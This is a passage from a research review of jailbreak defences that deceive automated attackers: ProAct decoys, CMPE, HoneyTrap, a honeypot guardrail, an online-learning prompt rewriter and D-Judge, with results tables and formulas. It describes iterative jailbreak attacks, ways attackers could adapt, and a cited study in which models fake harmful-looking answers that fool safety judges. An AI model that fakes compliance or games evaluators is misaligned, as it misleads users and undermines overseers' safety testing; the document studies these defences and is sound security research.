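The loop tests whether a decoy looks harmful, but no component checks that it is actually harmless. ProAct relies on the short summary and the defender's instructions to keep decoys harmless. The risk that a decoy contains real harmful content depends on which model writes it. Soosahabi and Namsani (2026), in *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems*, describe a similar defence from the company Keysight. They asked a model without refusal training to write misleading replies, and found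 real harmful content in several that a judge had scored highly. ProAct's defender is normally GPT-4.1 mini, a commercial OpenAI model with safety training, so its decoys should contain such content less often.

### Results on six target models

Zhao and colleagues tested ProAct on six target models: Vicuna-13B, Llama-3-8B, two sizes of Qwen2.5, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-4.1 mini. The attacks were PAIR, TAP, X-Teaming and DAGR, an earlier single-prompt attack by some of the same researchers. They used 100 goals from HarmBench, 50 from AdvBench, 100 from JailbreakBench and 100 from AIR-Bench, which covers activities that new regulations and company policies treat as harmful. The collections overlap because JailbreakBench takes almost half of its goals from HarmBench and AdvBench.

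The table shows some of the 96 combinations, including a weak result. The undefended rates are the same in both versions of the paper.

| Attack and target | Goals | No defence | ProAct, 2025 | ProAct, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP on Qwen-7B | AdvBench | 94% | 10% | 0% |
| DAGR on GPT-OSS | AdvBench | 94% | 26% | 2% |
| X-Teaming on GPT-OSS | HarmBench | 100% | 53% | 9% |
| X-Teaming on Qwen-7B | AIR-Bench | 97% | 80% | 78% |

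The 2025 version sent a decoy when it classified the user's intent as harmful, whereas the 2026 version sends one only after a refusal. This change may explain some of the improvement, but the versions may also differ in other ways.

In the revised tests, the success rate fell below 5% in 48 of the 96 combinations. In ten of the 96, it was already below 5% without a defence. Most of those ten were PAIR or TAP attacks on Llama-3-8B, which almost always refused.

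The HarmBench result for GPT-OSS may belong to GPT-4.1 mini. In the 2025 table, PAIR succeeded against undefended GPT-OSS on 58% of HarmBench goals, but on at most 7% of goals in the other collections. GPT-4.1 mini shows the opposite pattern, with 4% on HarmBench and at least 45% elsewhere. If the team swapped the two models' HarmBench columns, the fall from 100% to 9% is a result for GPT-4.1 mini.

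A larger test used all 3,817 goals the team had selected from AIR-Bench, with GPT-OSS as the target. X-Teaming succeeded on 88.7% of them without a defence and on 86.6% when a filter refused requests with harmful intent. Adding ProAct lowered the rate to 29.7%, so nearly all of the reduction came from the decoys.

The team also combined ProAct with other defences, so that each block triggered a decoy. With a safety reminder in the target's instructions, the largest drop in the attack success rate was from 84% to 16%. With an input filter, the largest drop was from 78% to 28%. An output filter called AutoDefense had already cut the rate to 26% in one test and 8% in another, and ProAct reduced both to zero. ProAct did less well in a test by Gong and colleagues, where X-Teaming's success rate against GPT-4o fell from 73% to 43%.

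### Why one detection can be enough

A filter that returns refusals has to catch every harmful attempt, because the attacker can keep trying. Zhao and colleagues point out that a filter that triggers decoys may need to catch only one, if the attacker's judge rates the decoy as a successful jailbreak and the search stops.

Soosahabi and Namsani derived a limit on how often an attack can succeed under such a defence. Let m be the chance that a prompt gets past detection and produces a harmful reply that the judge recognises. Let f be the chance that the defence detects the prompt and its decoy fools the judge. If the attacker accepts the first reported success, the chance that it is real is

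m / (m + f)

This limit holds no matter how many prompts the attacker sends. Without decoys, f is zero, and the chance of success approaches 100% as the number of prompts grows.

The next table applies the formula to a hypothetical attack in which every undetected prompt produces a real jailbreak, the judge always recognises it, and each decoy fools the judge 90% of the time.

| Prompts detected | Success in ten attempts, with refusals | Success with decoys |
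|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 6% |
| 80% | 89% | 22% |
| 20% | almost 100% | 82% |

Decoys help most when detection is good but imperfect. In the last row, the attack usually succeeds before the defence can send a decoy. X-Teaming's 78% success rate on Qwen-7B probably has a similar cause, because a compliant model is unlikely to refuse an attack that opens with innocent questions. A filter that catches more of the prompts would solve this problem, but a stronger decoy would not.

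### Counting a fooled judge as a defence

Zhao and colleagues say they took their success rates from the attack programs' own reports. This cannot be their whole method, because every decoy that fooled a judge would then have counted as a jailbreak.

The ProAct paper's analysis of why the defence worked treats a run that ended on a decoy as a successful defence, so the published rates are probably the reported successes minus those runs. The revised paper promises the code "shortly" but does not include it, so the counting rule remains unconfirmed.

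Subtracting these runs is reasonable if the decoys are harmless. But the attacker's judge still classifies every other reply as a jailbreak or not, so some of the successes against undefended models are probably false, including some behind the success rates close to 100%.

The same analysis reports that an average of 69% of successful defences on AIR-Bench came from misleading the judge, but the 24 published figures behind this average have a mean of about 74%. The averages by attack are 87% for X-Teaming, 86% for TAP, 78% for PAIR and 44% for DAGR.

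These percentages measure how many defended runs ended on a decoy, not how many jailbreaks the decoys prevented. On the full set of AIR-Bench goals, PAIR succeeded against undefended GPT-OSS only 2.2% of the time, yet 74% of the successful defences against PAIR on that model ended on a decoy. Nearly all of those attacks would have failed anyway. X-Teaming usually beats an undefended target, so its high percentage is much better evidence that the decoys prevented jailbreaks.

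### A similar defence with checked results

Soosahabi and Namsani separated what the attack programs reported from what they had achieved. Their defence, CMPE (Contextual Misdirection via Progressive Engagement), writes a decoy that opens by sounding cooperative, continues with a passage that a model builds from the shuffled words of the request, and ends with a follow-up question. A judge gave noticeably lower scores to decoys without the question.

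CMPE acts when Llama Guard classifies the target's reply as harmful, so it can replace a compliant reply that ProAct alone would let through.

The team ran each attack on 50 AdvBench goals, with Vicuna-13B as the target. They confirmed that the decoys that ended runs contained nothing harmful. Two language models then graded the other reported successes, and a person settled any disagreements. The table compares decoys with ordinary refusals. GPTFuzz searches by varying prompt templates, and AutoDAN-Turbo reuses approaches that worked earlier.

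| Attack | Reported, refusals | Real, refusals | Reported, decoys | Real, decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8 | 5 | 43 | 0 |
| GPTFuzz | 23 | 10 | 48 | 0 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 6 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| PAIR, adapted to decoys | 8 | 5 | 37 | 2 |

PAIR's reported successes rose from 8 to 43, while its real successes fell from 5 to 0. Its runs averaged 20 iterations instead of 45 because it often stopped at a decoy.

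AutoDAN-Turbo accepted only five decoys, and its other 45 runs used up their budget without a reported success. Soosahabi and Namsani suggest that the decoys' scores misled its choice of approach, which would mean that decoys can damage a search without ending it.

For the last row, the researchers warned PAIR's judge that the target might send cooperative-looking but useless replies. They also required the attack to send a promising prompt three times and get a passing reply at least twice. PAIR still accepted 35 decoys, so the warning helped little. PAIR's real successes rose to two, compared with five against refusals. These counts are too small to show whether the defence still had an advantage over refusals.

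A panel of judges may help an attacker more. In a simulation with six judges, the loosest rule required three of them to score a reply above 0.7 out of 1. Under that rule, the panel accepted 71% of decoys and missed 3% of harmful replies. When four judges had to score a reply above 0.9, the panel accepted 8% of decoys but missed 18% of harmful replies.

If the filter misses 5% of harmful prompts, the stricter rule raises the limit on attack success from 7% to 35%. Checking five reported successes by hand, instead of one, raises it further, to 88%. The stricter rule benefits the attacker overall, because it raises the limit fivefold and discards 18% of real successes, although Soosahabi and Namsani emphasise this loss and the effort of checking by hand. The harmful replies in the simulation were direct and easy to recognise, so a strict panel might miss more harmful replies in a real attack.

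### The same model on both sides

In the main tests of ProAct, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the attacks, judged the replies, wrote the decoys and served as the surrogate evaluator. Zhao and colleagues say that the surrogate has no special knowledge of the attacker's judge. But a decoy that passes one judge built on GPT-4.1 mini is likely to pass another, because the two have the same weaknesses.

The team checked this by giving 100 decoys from PAIR runs to a different judge, which scored compliance from 1 to 5. The decoys averaged 4.80 when the judge used GPT-4.1 mini and 4.52 when it used GPT-5. The stronger model therefore still rated the decoys as highly compliant, but many attacks stop only at the maximum score. The averages imply that between 80% and 95% of the decoys scored a 5 with GPT-4.1 mini, and between 52% and 88% with GPT-5.

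The type of decoy also matters. When the defender could use only ROT13, a simple letter-substitution code, 84% of decoys passed a surrogate built on the small GPT-4.1 nano, but only 59% passed one built on GPT-5. When the defender could choose any style, 89% passed the GPT-5 surrogate. An attacker who expected encoded nonsense could decode the text before judging it, or have the judge reject anything unreadable. Zhao and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about ProAct.

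ProAct works better with more capable models. Replacing GPT-4.1 nano with GPT-5 as the decoy writer lowered the attack success rate from 35% to 19%. The same upgrade to the surrogate evaluator lowered it only from 20% to 17%, so a provider could use a cheap evaluator and spend more on the writer.

Other research suggests that fake answers can fool judges from several developers. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) instructed more than 80 models to answer harmful requests with replies that looked harmful but were deliberately flawed. The fakes fooled all the judges tested, including two designed to distinguish compliance from accurate help, and more capable models wrote more convincing ones. These models saw the full request, whereas ProAct's defender works from only a few words.

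### The cost to ordinary users

ProAct adds little computation to an ordinary request. Zhao and colleagues measured the average number of extra tokens that each type of defence reads and writes.

| Defence | Ordinary request: read / written | Harmful request: read / written |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | 267 / 2 | 267 / 2 |
| ProAct | 374 / 3 | 1,476 / 814 |
| Output filter | 1,710 / 2,037 | 1,710 / 3,719 |

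Only the refusal check runs on most ordinary requests, so ProAct uses close to the same compute as an input filter on them. A harmful request takes more compute because the defender may have to write several decoys.

The team also found that ProAct left IFEval scores unchanged to two decimal places for both GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen-32B. IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, such as a word limit or a required format. It contains few requests that a model would refuse, so ProAct almost never had to act. The result shows that the defence leaves normal answers alone, but gives little evidence of how it affects people whose harmless requests the model refuses.

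Such people could receive most of the decoys, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful, and the target refuses all of these but also refuses 0.5% of harmless requests by mistake. Out of 100,000 requests, it would refuse 100 harmful ones and about 500 harmless ones. If every refusal triggered a decoy, about five in six decoys would be replies to harmless requests.

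People whose harmless questions are openly refused may be annoyed, but they know to rephrase the question or look elsewhere. A decoy looks like an answer, so someone who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix might waste time trying to decode a meaningless string, or might trust a plausible reply that is wrong. To measure this harm, researchers would need to run ProAct on harmless questions that models often refuse, and record what people receive and whether they believe it.

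### The honesty objection

Zhao and colleagues try to limit the risk to ordinary users by using decoys only against malicious requests. They do not discuss whether a provider should deceive the people it classes as malicious, and they list only benefits in their impact statement.

*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* reports that many models, when given the choice to refuse a harmful request, comply or fake an answer, faked one without any added defence. The paper accepts that this could hinder attackers, who would have to check whether a reply was useful as well as whether the model had refused. It also allows that deception might be justifiable if it prevented imminent harm. But it advises against encouraging the behaviour because dishonesty might spread to other situations, give providers a false sense of security and destroy users' trust.

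ProAct carries less risk that lying will spread to the target model's other answers, because a separate component writes the decoys and nobody trains the target to lie. The risk would be greater if a provider trained the target to produce decoys itself. Soosahabi and Namsani raise this option but warn that it could increase false or confusing answers. In either case, users who know that a service sometimes sends decoys have a reason to doubt its real answers.

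Decoys also interfere with safety testing. Outside researchers who run PAIR against a protected service would record many jailbreaks that never happened, as the 43 reported successes against CMPE show. A provider could log its decoys and share the log with trusted testers, but other researchers would have to verify each success themselves.

Soosahabi and Namsani did not study the effect on ordinary users either. They suggest that decoys best suit systems where software agents interact with each other, so that the defence does not directly mislead a person. They accept that chatbots may sometimes need to refuse clearly to warn people or explain a policy.

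A provider could also send decoys only after several open refusals, when an automated attack is more likely. Fewer innocent people would then receive false answers, but the attacker would get more chances before the first decoy. In the hypothetical attack with 80% detection, waiting for three refusals would raise the attacker's success rate from 22% to 60%.

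## Honeypots and defences that learn during an attack

ProAct handles each refused request separately, while three other defences respond to a series of attempts. HoneyTrap keeps the attacker busy with vague and misleading answers, and Active Honeypot Guardrail asks questions meant to expose hostile intent. An online learning defence retrains part of itself as attacks arrive, and it has the best evidence of working against attacks that use feedback. HoneyTrap's main test appears to have used conversations written in advance, and the guardrail was tested against only one attack.

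### HoneyTrap: prolonging the exchange

In computer security, a honeypot is a fake target that attracts attackers and wastes their time. *HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to conversations with a language model. Its defence has four agents, each a language model with its own instructions.

- The Threat Interceptor pauses briefly and then gives a vague answer.
- The Misdirection Controller writes long, technical-sounding answers that suggest the attacker is close to success but contain nothing useful.
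- The Forensic Tracker records the attacker's messages and reports on how the attack is developing.
- The System Harmonizer reviews the other agents' answers and advises them on how to mislead the attacker better.

The agents have instructions to answer harmless questions normally. As a conversation looks more hostile, the delays grow and the answers become more misleading. In one example, the system's estimated probability that the user was malicious rose from 9% to 34% and then 55% over three messages.

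A reply takes 1.2 to 1.5 seconds, which hardly slows an automated attack. A program that sent 60 queries one after another would wait about 90 seconds in total. HoneyTrap can slow such a program much more only by making it send more queries.

ProAct, by contrast, is designed to end the search early. Li and colleagues count a reply as misleading if a judge gives it exactly 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. But an attack such as X-Teaming, which stops at a 5, would continue after a 2.

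### A test with scripted attackers

The test set, MTJ-Pro, contains 100 hostile and 100 harmless conversations of 3 to 10 turns. The hostile ones start innocently and escalate in one of seven ways. In the published example, the attacker's messages follow one another with no replies from the model. In another version, two of the messages open with "Right!" and "Exactly", as if the model had agreed.

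The attacker's messages therefore seem to have been written in advance, so a misleading reply would not have changed them. The test shows how well HoneyTrap resists escalation, but not whether it disrupts a search that uses feedback.

Li and colleagues report that HoneyTrap reduced attack success by 68.77% on average compared with four other defences, which all add fixed instructions to the prompt. The figure does not compare HoneyTrap with an undefended model. A conversation counts as a successful attack if any reply scores 4 or 5. The next table gives the number of successful attacks in the 100 hostile conversations, calculated from the published rates for the seven kinds of escalation.

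| Target model | Best of the other defences | HoneyTrap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9 | 6 |
| GPT-4 | 8 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | 12 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25 | 10 |

HoneyTrap's advantage on the two OpenAI models is only two or three conversations. The paper's averages differ slightly from these counts and give reductions of 37% to 64% compared with the best alternative.

HoneyTrap did less well when other graders checked the results. According to human graders, attacks succeeded 6% of the time against HoneyTrap and 5% against Self-Reminder, which tells the model to behave responsibly. With a second judge model, the rates were 7% and 2%. Li and colleagues nevertheless state that HoneyTrap had the lowest attack success rate under every judge.

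HoneyTrap gave at least one misleading reply in 53% to 67% of hostile conversations, compared with 24% to 32% for the best alternative on each model. A large gap is unsurprising because the alternatives were not designed to mislead. A conversation can count as both misled and successful if one reply scores 2 and another scores 5.

The paper also reports a test with adaptive attackers, though they neither knew about the defence nor adjusted to it. Li and colleagues condensed each attack into a single elaborate prompt, using four styles. Success rates ranged from 2% to 17%, and misleading replies appeared in 13% to 74% of cases. The published results include no undefended model for comparison. Because each attack was a single message, HoneyTrap had no exchange to prolong and the attacker could not learn from a reply.

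### Measuring what an attack costs

Li and colleagues measure attacker cost as the average number of tokens in a conversation. They give inconsistent figures for how much their defence increases it: 149% in the summary, 39% to 62% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a factor of 19.8 elsewhere. The measure also rises whenever the defence writes longer replies, which the Misdirection Controller is instructed to do. The provider has to generate those replies, and *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) warns that defences with several rounds of processing can become prohibitively expensive.

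A more useful measure is the cost of each success. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, calculate it as

cost per success = average attacker budget / attack success rate

Suppose an attack uses 10,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds half the time, so that each success takes an average of 20,000 tokens. A defence that doubles the length of the conversation raises this to 40,000. A defence that leaves the length unchanged but cuts the success rate to 10% raises it to 100,000.

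TRACE trains a model to weigh an innocent and a hostile reading of the whole conversation before each reply. The model then answers, answers cautiously or refuses. Across seven multi-turn attacks, TRACE cut the average success rate from 74.9% to 14.5%. Even if each attempt took the same effort as before, an attacker would need about five times as much effort per success.

Another approach is to count queries, because each one gives the provider a chance to notice the attack. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, reduce the credit for a success that needs extra queries:

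score = 1 − 0.2 × (K / N)²

K is the number of queries after the first, and N is the maximum allowed. A success on the first query scores 1 and a success on the last scores 0.8. But in the reported tests, PAIR's score was exactly 80% of its ordinary success rate on all three target models. On one model, for example, it was 48% instead of 60%. Every success therefore received the full penalty, and the new measure added no information about how quickly PAIR succeeded.

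*AI Security Leaderboard* estimates how many dollars an attacker would expect to spend before finding a jailbreak that works on a set share of the requests in one subject area. The estimate includes the cost of confirming that the jailbreak is reliable. False successes could raise that cost even when they do not end the search.

### Active Honeypot Guardrail: questions as bait

*Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (Wu, Wang and Liao, 2025) describes a two-part system that uses conversation to find out what a user wants. A response filter rewrites the target model's reply to remove steps, quantities and other details that someone could act on. A bait model, a fine-tuned version of Llama-3 8B, adds a follow-up question about what the user plans to do next.

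The system chooses a question by assigning the request to one of 13 sensitive topics and one of six stages of activity, such as creation or distribution. The question hints at further help without supplying any. The hint is meant to lead an attacker to ask for something more explicit, which would give the system stronger grounds to intervene. A judge model assesses these responses over several turns.

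Wu and colleagues score bait on two scales from 0 to 1. The feasibility score F is 0 for general information, 0.5 for specific but unusable information and 1 for instructions someone could follow. The attractiveness score A runs in an unexpected direction: 0 means that the user clearly followed the bait, and 1 means that the user ignored or distrusted it. Low is therefore good on both scales. The combined score is their harmonic mean:

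HUS = 2AF / (A + F)

A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of two numbers. When high scores are good, one bad score therefore keeps the result low. Here low scores are good, so one good score can hide a bad one. The table compares this formula with a corrected version that replaces A with 1 − A and F with 1 − F, so that 1 is best.

| Bait | A | F | Published formula (low is good) | Corrected version (high is good) |
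|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless and followed | 0 | 0 | undefined | 1 |
| Harmless but ignored | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Followed, but gives usable instructions | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wu and colleagues' average scores | 0.082 | 0.075 | 0.078 | 0.92 |

The published formula gives the lowest possible score to both useless and dangerous bait, and no score to perfect bait. The separate averages are more informative. They suggest that the attacker usually followed the bait and that the replies seldom contained usable instructions.

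The experiment used GPT-4o and one attack, ActorAttack, which revises its prompts in response to the model's replies. GPT-4o alone stopped 19.96% of attacks, and the full system stopped 98.05%. Because the attacker used feedback, this test resembles a refinement loop more closely than HoneyTrap's test does. But both parts of the system were active, so the filter rather than the bait may account for most of the improvement.

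Wu and colleagues count letting a harmless request through as a defence success, but their test set contained no harmless requests, so a system that blocked every request would have scored 100%. They call the paper a "very simple preprint" and promise larger tests.

The test includes no harmless users, so it also cannot measure whether following the bait is good evidence of hostile intent. Suppose one conversation in a thousand is hostile, and 90% of attackers and 30% of ordinary users follow each bait question. If the responses are independent, each question a user follows triples the odds that the user is hostile, but after three the probability is still only about 2.6%.

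### Online learning: a moving target

Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025), in *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, use a small language model to rewrite each prompt before it reaches the target model, instead of changing the reply. They first train this rewriter to recover the plain harmful request behind a disguised one. They then train it with reinforcement learning, rewarding rewrites that lead the target to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones well.

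The rewriter continues to learn during use. If the target's reply contains any of 208 stock refusal phrases, the system treats the prompt as harmful and adjusts the rewriter to make refusal more likely. It updates the rewriter after every five inputs. A refusal still gives the attacker information, but the attacker's next prompt usually resembles the one that just failed, so the defence may already have adapted to it.

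A long series of similar prompts could push the rewriter too far in one direction and make it worse at everything else. To limit this, the system mixes in examples from the original training, penalises large departures from the original parameters, and reduces repeated changes through Past-Direction Gradient Damping.

The damping method splits each proposed update g into two parts. One part, g∥, points in the same direction as a running average of past updates, and the other, g⊥, is at right angles to it. The system then applies

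g′ = 0.01 g∥ + g⊥

Damping nearly removes the part of an update that repeats past updates and keeps the new part. For example, if past updates pointed along the first of two axes, a new update of (3, 1) would become (0.03, 1). Removing damping raised the attack success rate on Llama 3 by 10.9 percentage points, more than removing any other component did.

Kaneko and colleagues ran five iterative attacks directly against the defended models, so the defence affected the feedback each attack received. They also excluded the attack being tested from the rewriter's initial training. The table shows the results for PAIR and TAP, graded by Llama Guard.

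| Attack and target | No defence | Best other prompt-rewriting defence | Rewriter, no online learning | Rewriter, online learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, GPT-4o mini | 69% | 56% | 43% | 30% |
| PAIR, OLMo 2 13B | 88% | 63% | 58% | 32% |
| PAIR, Llama 3 70B | 98% | 66% | 61% | 31% |
| TAP, GPT-4o mini | 62% | 50% | 41% | 24% |
| TAP, OLMo 2 13B | 78% | 57% | 50% | 35% |
| TAP, Llama 3 70B | 91% | 58% | 45% | 32% |

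Online learning removed roughly 30% to 50% of the successes that remained with a fixed rewriter. As with OpenAI's moderation classifier, a flag from Llama Guard does not mean that the jailbreak was useful.

Some of the gain probably came from learning the general style of an attack. The rewriter kept learning throughout the evaluation, so by the later goals it had seen many prompts from the same attack. A single PAIR search of 20 prompts would trigger only four updates if no other prompts arrived in between. Online learning also helped against two attacks that use no feedback. Resetting the rewriter before each goal would show how much it disrupts an individual search.

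On harmless tasks, the team measured perplexity, which is lower when a model finds the reference answer less surprising. With the full defence, perplexity fell from 6.8 to 5.9 for GPT-4o mini and from 7.2 to 6.3 for OLMo 2. The fall from 7.4 to 7.0 for Llama 3 was not statistically significant. Rewriting may have made ordinary prompts clearer. The fixed rewriter did slightly better on all three models, so online learning made results on harmless tasks slightly worse. The average delay increased by only a few milliseconds.

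### When the defence mistakes a harmless user for an attacker

The three defences take different things from an attacker, and a mistake has different consequences under each.

| Defence | What the attacker loses | What a misclassified user may get |
|---|---|---|
| HoneyTrap | Time and tokens | Vague or misleading answers, possibly for many turns |
| Active Honeypot Guardrail | A clear signal of what the model will reveal | An answer without practical details, and a leading question |
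| Online learning | A fixed target | A refusal, which makes similar refusals more likely |

HoneyTrap is open to the same honesty objection as ProAct's decoys, and a longer deception gives a harmless user mistaken for an attacker more time to act on bad information. Li and colleagues report average helpfulness scores between 7.1 and 8.4 on harmless conversations, but they don't report scores without the defence or a false alarm rate. The conversations covered general tasks such as writing, mathematics and coding, which would rarely look hostile.

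The guardrail's filtered answer may still be useful, but the user's response to the leading question counts as evidence, so someone who answers out of curiosity could look more suspicious.

The online learning defence refuses openly, so users know they have not received an answer. But it treats every refusal as correct. If the target model wrongly refuses a harmless question, the update could make it refuse similar questions from other people. The examples from the original training should limit this effect, but Kaneko and colleagues did not report how often the defence refused harmless prompts.

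*A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, 2026) describes a defence that writes a rule after each successful attack and applies it to later prompts that use the same method. When it was tested against four attack methods on a Gemini model, attack success rates fell to nearly zero after the first batch of 20 prompts.

Hu and Hooi also tested Qwen2.5-7B on harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer process. It refused 3.6% of them with no stored rules and 9.6% after the system had learned rules from all four attack methods, although the paper's summary states that such refusals do not increase. They attribute the increase to the classifier that matches prompts to rules, not to the growing number of rules. But the classifier's mistakes cause refusals only when there are rules to apply, so this defence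 becomes more likely to refuse harmless requests as it learns.

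## D-Judge: rewording replies so that the judge misreads them

D-Judge, which Gong and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses a small language model to reword each of the target model's replies without changing its substance, so that an attacker's judge rates it as more harmful than the original. The attack then stops too early or builds on the wrong prompt. In the team's main test, the average success rate of five multi-turn attacks fell from 58.3% to 8.6%, but the team had given all five a control rule that depends on the judge's scores. D-Judge was much less effective when the attacker used a newer judge.

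### The rewriter and the gate

D-Judge sits between the target model and the user, and handles each reply in three steps.

1. The rewriter, a fine-tuned version of the small open model Qwen3-4B-Instruct, produces a new wording.
2. The Semantic Gate checks whether the new wording means the same as the original.
3. If it does, the user receives the new wording. If not, the rewriter tries again, up to five times.

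The gate uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, which estimates whether one text follows from another. It accepts a rewrite only if the original and the rewrite each follow from the other. For example, "The shop opens at nine" follows from "The shop opens at nine and closes at five", but not the other way round. The gate would therefore reject a rewrite that dropped or added the closing time.

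The rewriter is a model instructed to use direct commands and confident language. It must remove warnings and hedges such as "might", but keep every fact and add none. Removing warnings can conflict with keeping every fact, because a warning often contains one. The team found the rewriter's instruction with an automatic prompt optimiser, which searched for the wording that produced the highest share of rewrites that both changed the judge's score and passed the gate.

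In the team's example, a user asks about copyright infringement. The original reply describes in general terms what some people do and mentions the legal penalties. Llama Guard gives it a 0.47 probability of being unsafe, and a judge scores it 3 out of 5. A reworded reply contains the same methods and penalties but phrases them as commands, which raises Llama Guard's probability to 0.9997 and the judge's score to 4. A third version, with more hedging than the original, gets 0.20 and 2. The NLI model classifies both new versions as equivalent to the original.

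The gate thus treats a description of what some people do and an instruction to do it as having the same meaning. They contain the same facts, but the instruction also recommends the act. The judge's higher score is partly justified, because its five-point scale reserves the top score for replies that endorse the user's aim as well as fulfil it.

### How reliable the gate is

To test the gate, people compared 100 rewrites with the original replies and decided whether each pair gave the same amount of usable information. Half of the rewrites sounded more harmful than the original and half less. Of the rewrites that the gate accepted, people considered 90% faithful (its precision). The table gives the counts implied by its precision, recall (72%) and accuracy (73%).

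| People's judgement | Gate accepted | Gate rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Same usable information | 54 | 21 |
| Different usable information | 6 | 19 |

Three-quarters of the rewrites were faithful, so a gate that accepted everything would have had a precision of 75%. The real gate let through 6 of the 25 unfaithful rewrites. A simpler check, which compares numerical summaries of the two texts, made only two more mistakes than the gate across the whole sample.

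Repeated attempts make these errors more likely to reach users. Suppose the rewriter can't make a certain reply sound harmful without changing its content, so every attempt is unfaithful. If the gate's errors were independent, it would pass at least one of five attempts about 75% of the time. Its errors on versions of the same reply are probably correlated, so the true figure should be lower.

### Training data

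The training data came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of questions and answers for safety research. Gong and colleagues took 17,988 replies and generated ten new versions of each, five meant to sound more harmful and five meant to sound less harmful. Llama Guard then estimated how likely each version was to be unsafe. A version counted as a success if this probability moved in the intended direction:

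Δp = p(unsafe, new version) − p(unsafe, original)

| Intended direction | Versions | Passed the meaning check | Passed and moved as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful | 89,940 | 64,994 | 61,379 |
| Less harmful | 89,940 | 59,092 | 53,826 |

More than 90% of the versions that passed the meaning check moved the score in the intended direction, though even the smallest change counted. The harmful-sounding versions raised the score by 0.22 on average, less than half the rise in the copyright example.

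### Two stages of training

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the rewriter learns to reproduce example answers. The team built 64,902 pairs from the new versions. In each pair, the input x is the instruction followed by a milder version of a reply, and the output y is a more harmful-sounding version of the same reply. For each pair the loss is

L₁ = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

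Here yₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the rewriter assigns to it given the input and the earlier tokens. Training lowers the loss by making the example output more probable. Neither side of a pair is the original reply, so the two sides differ more in tone than an original and one of its rewrites would.

Copying examples teaches the rewriter what such a text looks like, but it treats every token alike. A judge may react strongly to a few words and ignore the rest. The second stage therefore uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers where one is better than the other. For each original reply, the team took the rewrites with the highest and lowest unsafe probabilities and a third whose probability was closest to the original's. These gave up to three pairs per reply and 44,635 in total. In each pair, the preferred rewrite, y⁺,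 is the one that Llama Guard considers more likely to be unsafe. The loss is

L₂ = −log σ(β [log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))])

In this stage, x is the instruction followed by the original reply. π is the probability that the rewriter in training gives to a whole text, and π₀ is the probability given by a fixed copy of the rewriter made after the first stage. σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly preferences count.

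At the start, the rewriter and its copy are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. With β set to 1, if training doubles the probability of the preferred text and halves that of the other, the loss falls to 0.22. The comparison with the fixed copy discourages the rewriter from moving too far from what it learned in the first stage.

DPO needs only a ranking of the rewrites, not accurate scores. Gong and colleagues argue that this suits judges, which are often more consistent when ranking texts than when scoring them.

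Adding the second stage usually increased the share of rewrites that both passed the gate and raised a judge's score. This share excludes replies that already had the top score. With GPT-4o as judge and a five-point scale, it rose from 54.5% after the first stage to 67.9% after both. With GPT-5.4 and a stricter four-point scale, it fell slightly, from 46.5% to 45.4%.

### Results against five multi-turn attacks

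The main test used 159 HarmBench goals, with GPT-4o as both the target model and the in-loop judge, which scored on a five-point scale. The team counted successes from the target's original replies, not from the judge's verdicts.

The table includes Qwen3Guard, a filter model that did best among the established defences tested. It also includes a version of D-Judge that uses GPT-4.1 mini as the rewriter, with an optimised instruction but no special training.

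| Attack | No defence | Qwen3Guard | D-Judge with GPT-4.1 mini | D-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 81.8% | 54.7% | 13.8% | 12.0% |
| Chain of Attack | 75.5% | 54.1% | 15.1% | 6.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 37.1% | 20.1% | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 24.1% | 15.1% | 11.3% | 5.0% |
| X-Teaming | 73.0% | 58.0% | 18.2% | 17.0% |
| Average | 58.3% | 40.4% | 12.3% | 8.6% |

The untrained rewriter provided most of the protection. It lowered the average to 12.3%, and on X-Teaming it was only about two goals behind the trained one. The trained model's main practical advantage may be that it is small enough for a provider to run cheaply.

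A more capable model does not necessarily rewrite better. Only 16.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites passed the gate and raised GPT-4o's score on the five-point scale, compared with 58.6% for GPT-4.1 mini. This may be because GPT-5.4 was less willing to make a text sound harmful.

### A control rule that suits the defence

Gong and colleagues rebuilt all five attacks around the same control rule, which uses the judge's scores to decide when to move on and when to stop. This makes the attacks easier to compare, but it also makes them all depend on the scores that D-Judge corrupts.

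Only X-Teaming originally worked this way. Zhang and colleagues, a group with several of the same members, list each attack's control rule in their benchmark of multi-turn attacks. Crescendo, ActorBreaker and Foot-In-The-Door retry when the target refuses, while Chain of Attack measures how close the reply's meaning is to the harmful goal.

Score-guided control makes some attacks stronger when nobody interferes with the scores. Zhang and colleagues found that Crescendo succeeded against GPT-4o on 78.6% of goals with its refusal-guided rule and on 84.3% with X-Teaming's methods of revision and control. But an attacker who suspected that D-Judge was in use could return to the refusal-guided rule, which, on these figures, would lower its success rate against an undefended model by about six percentage points.

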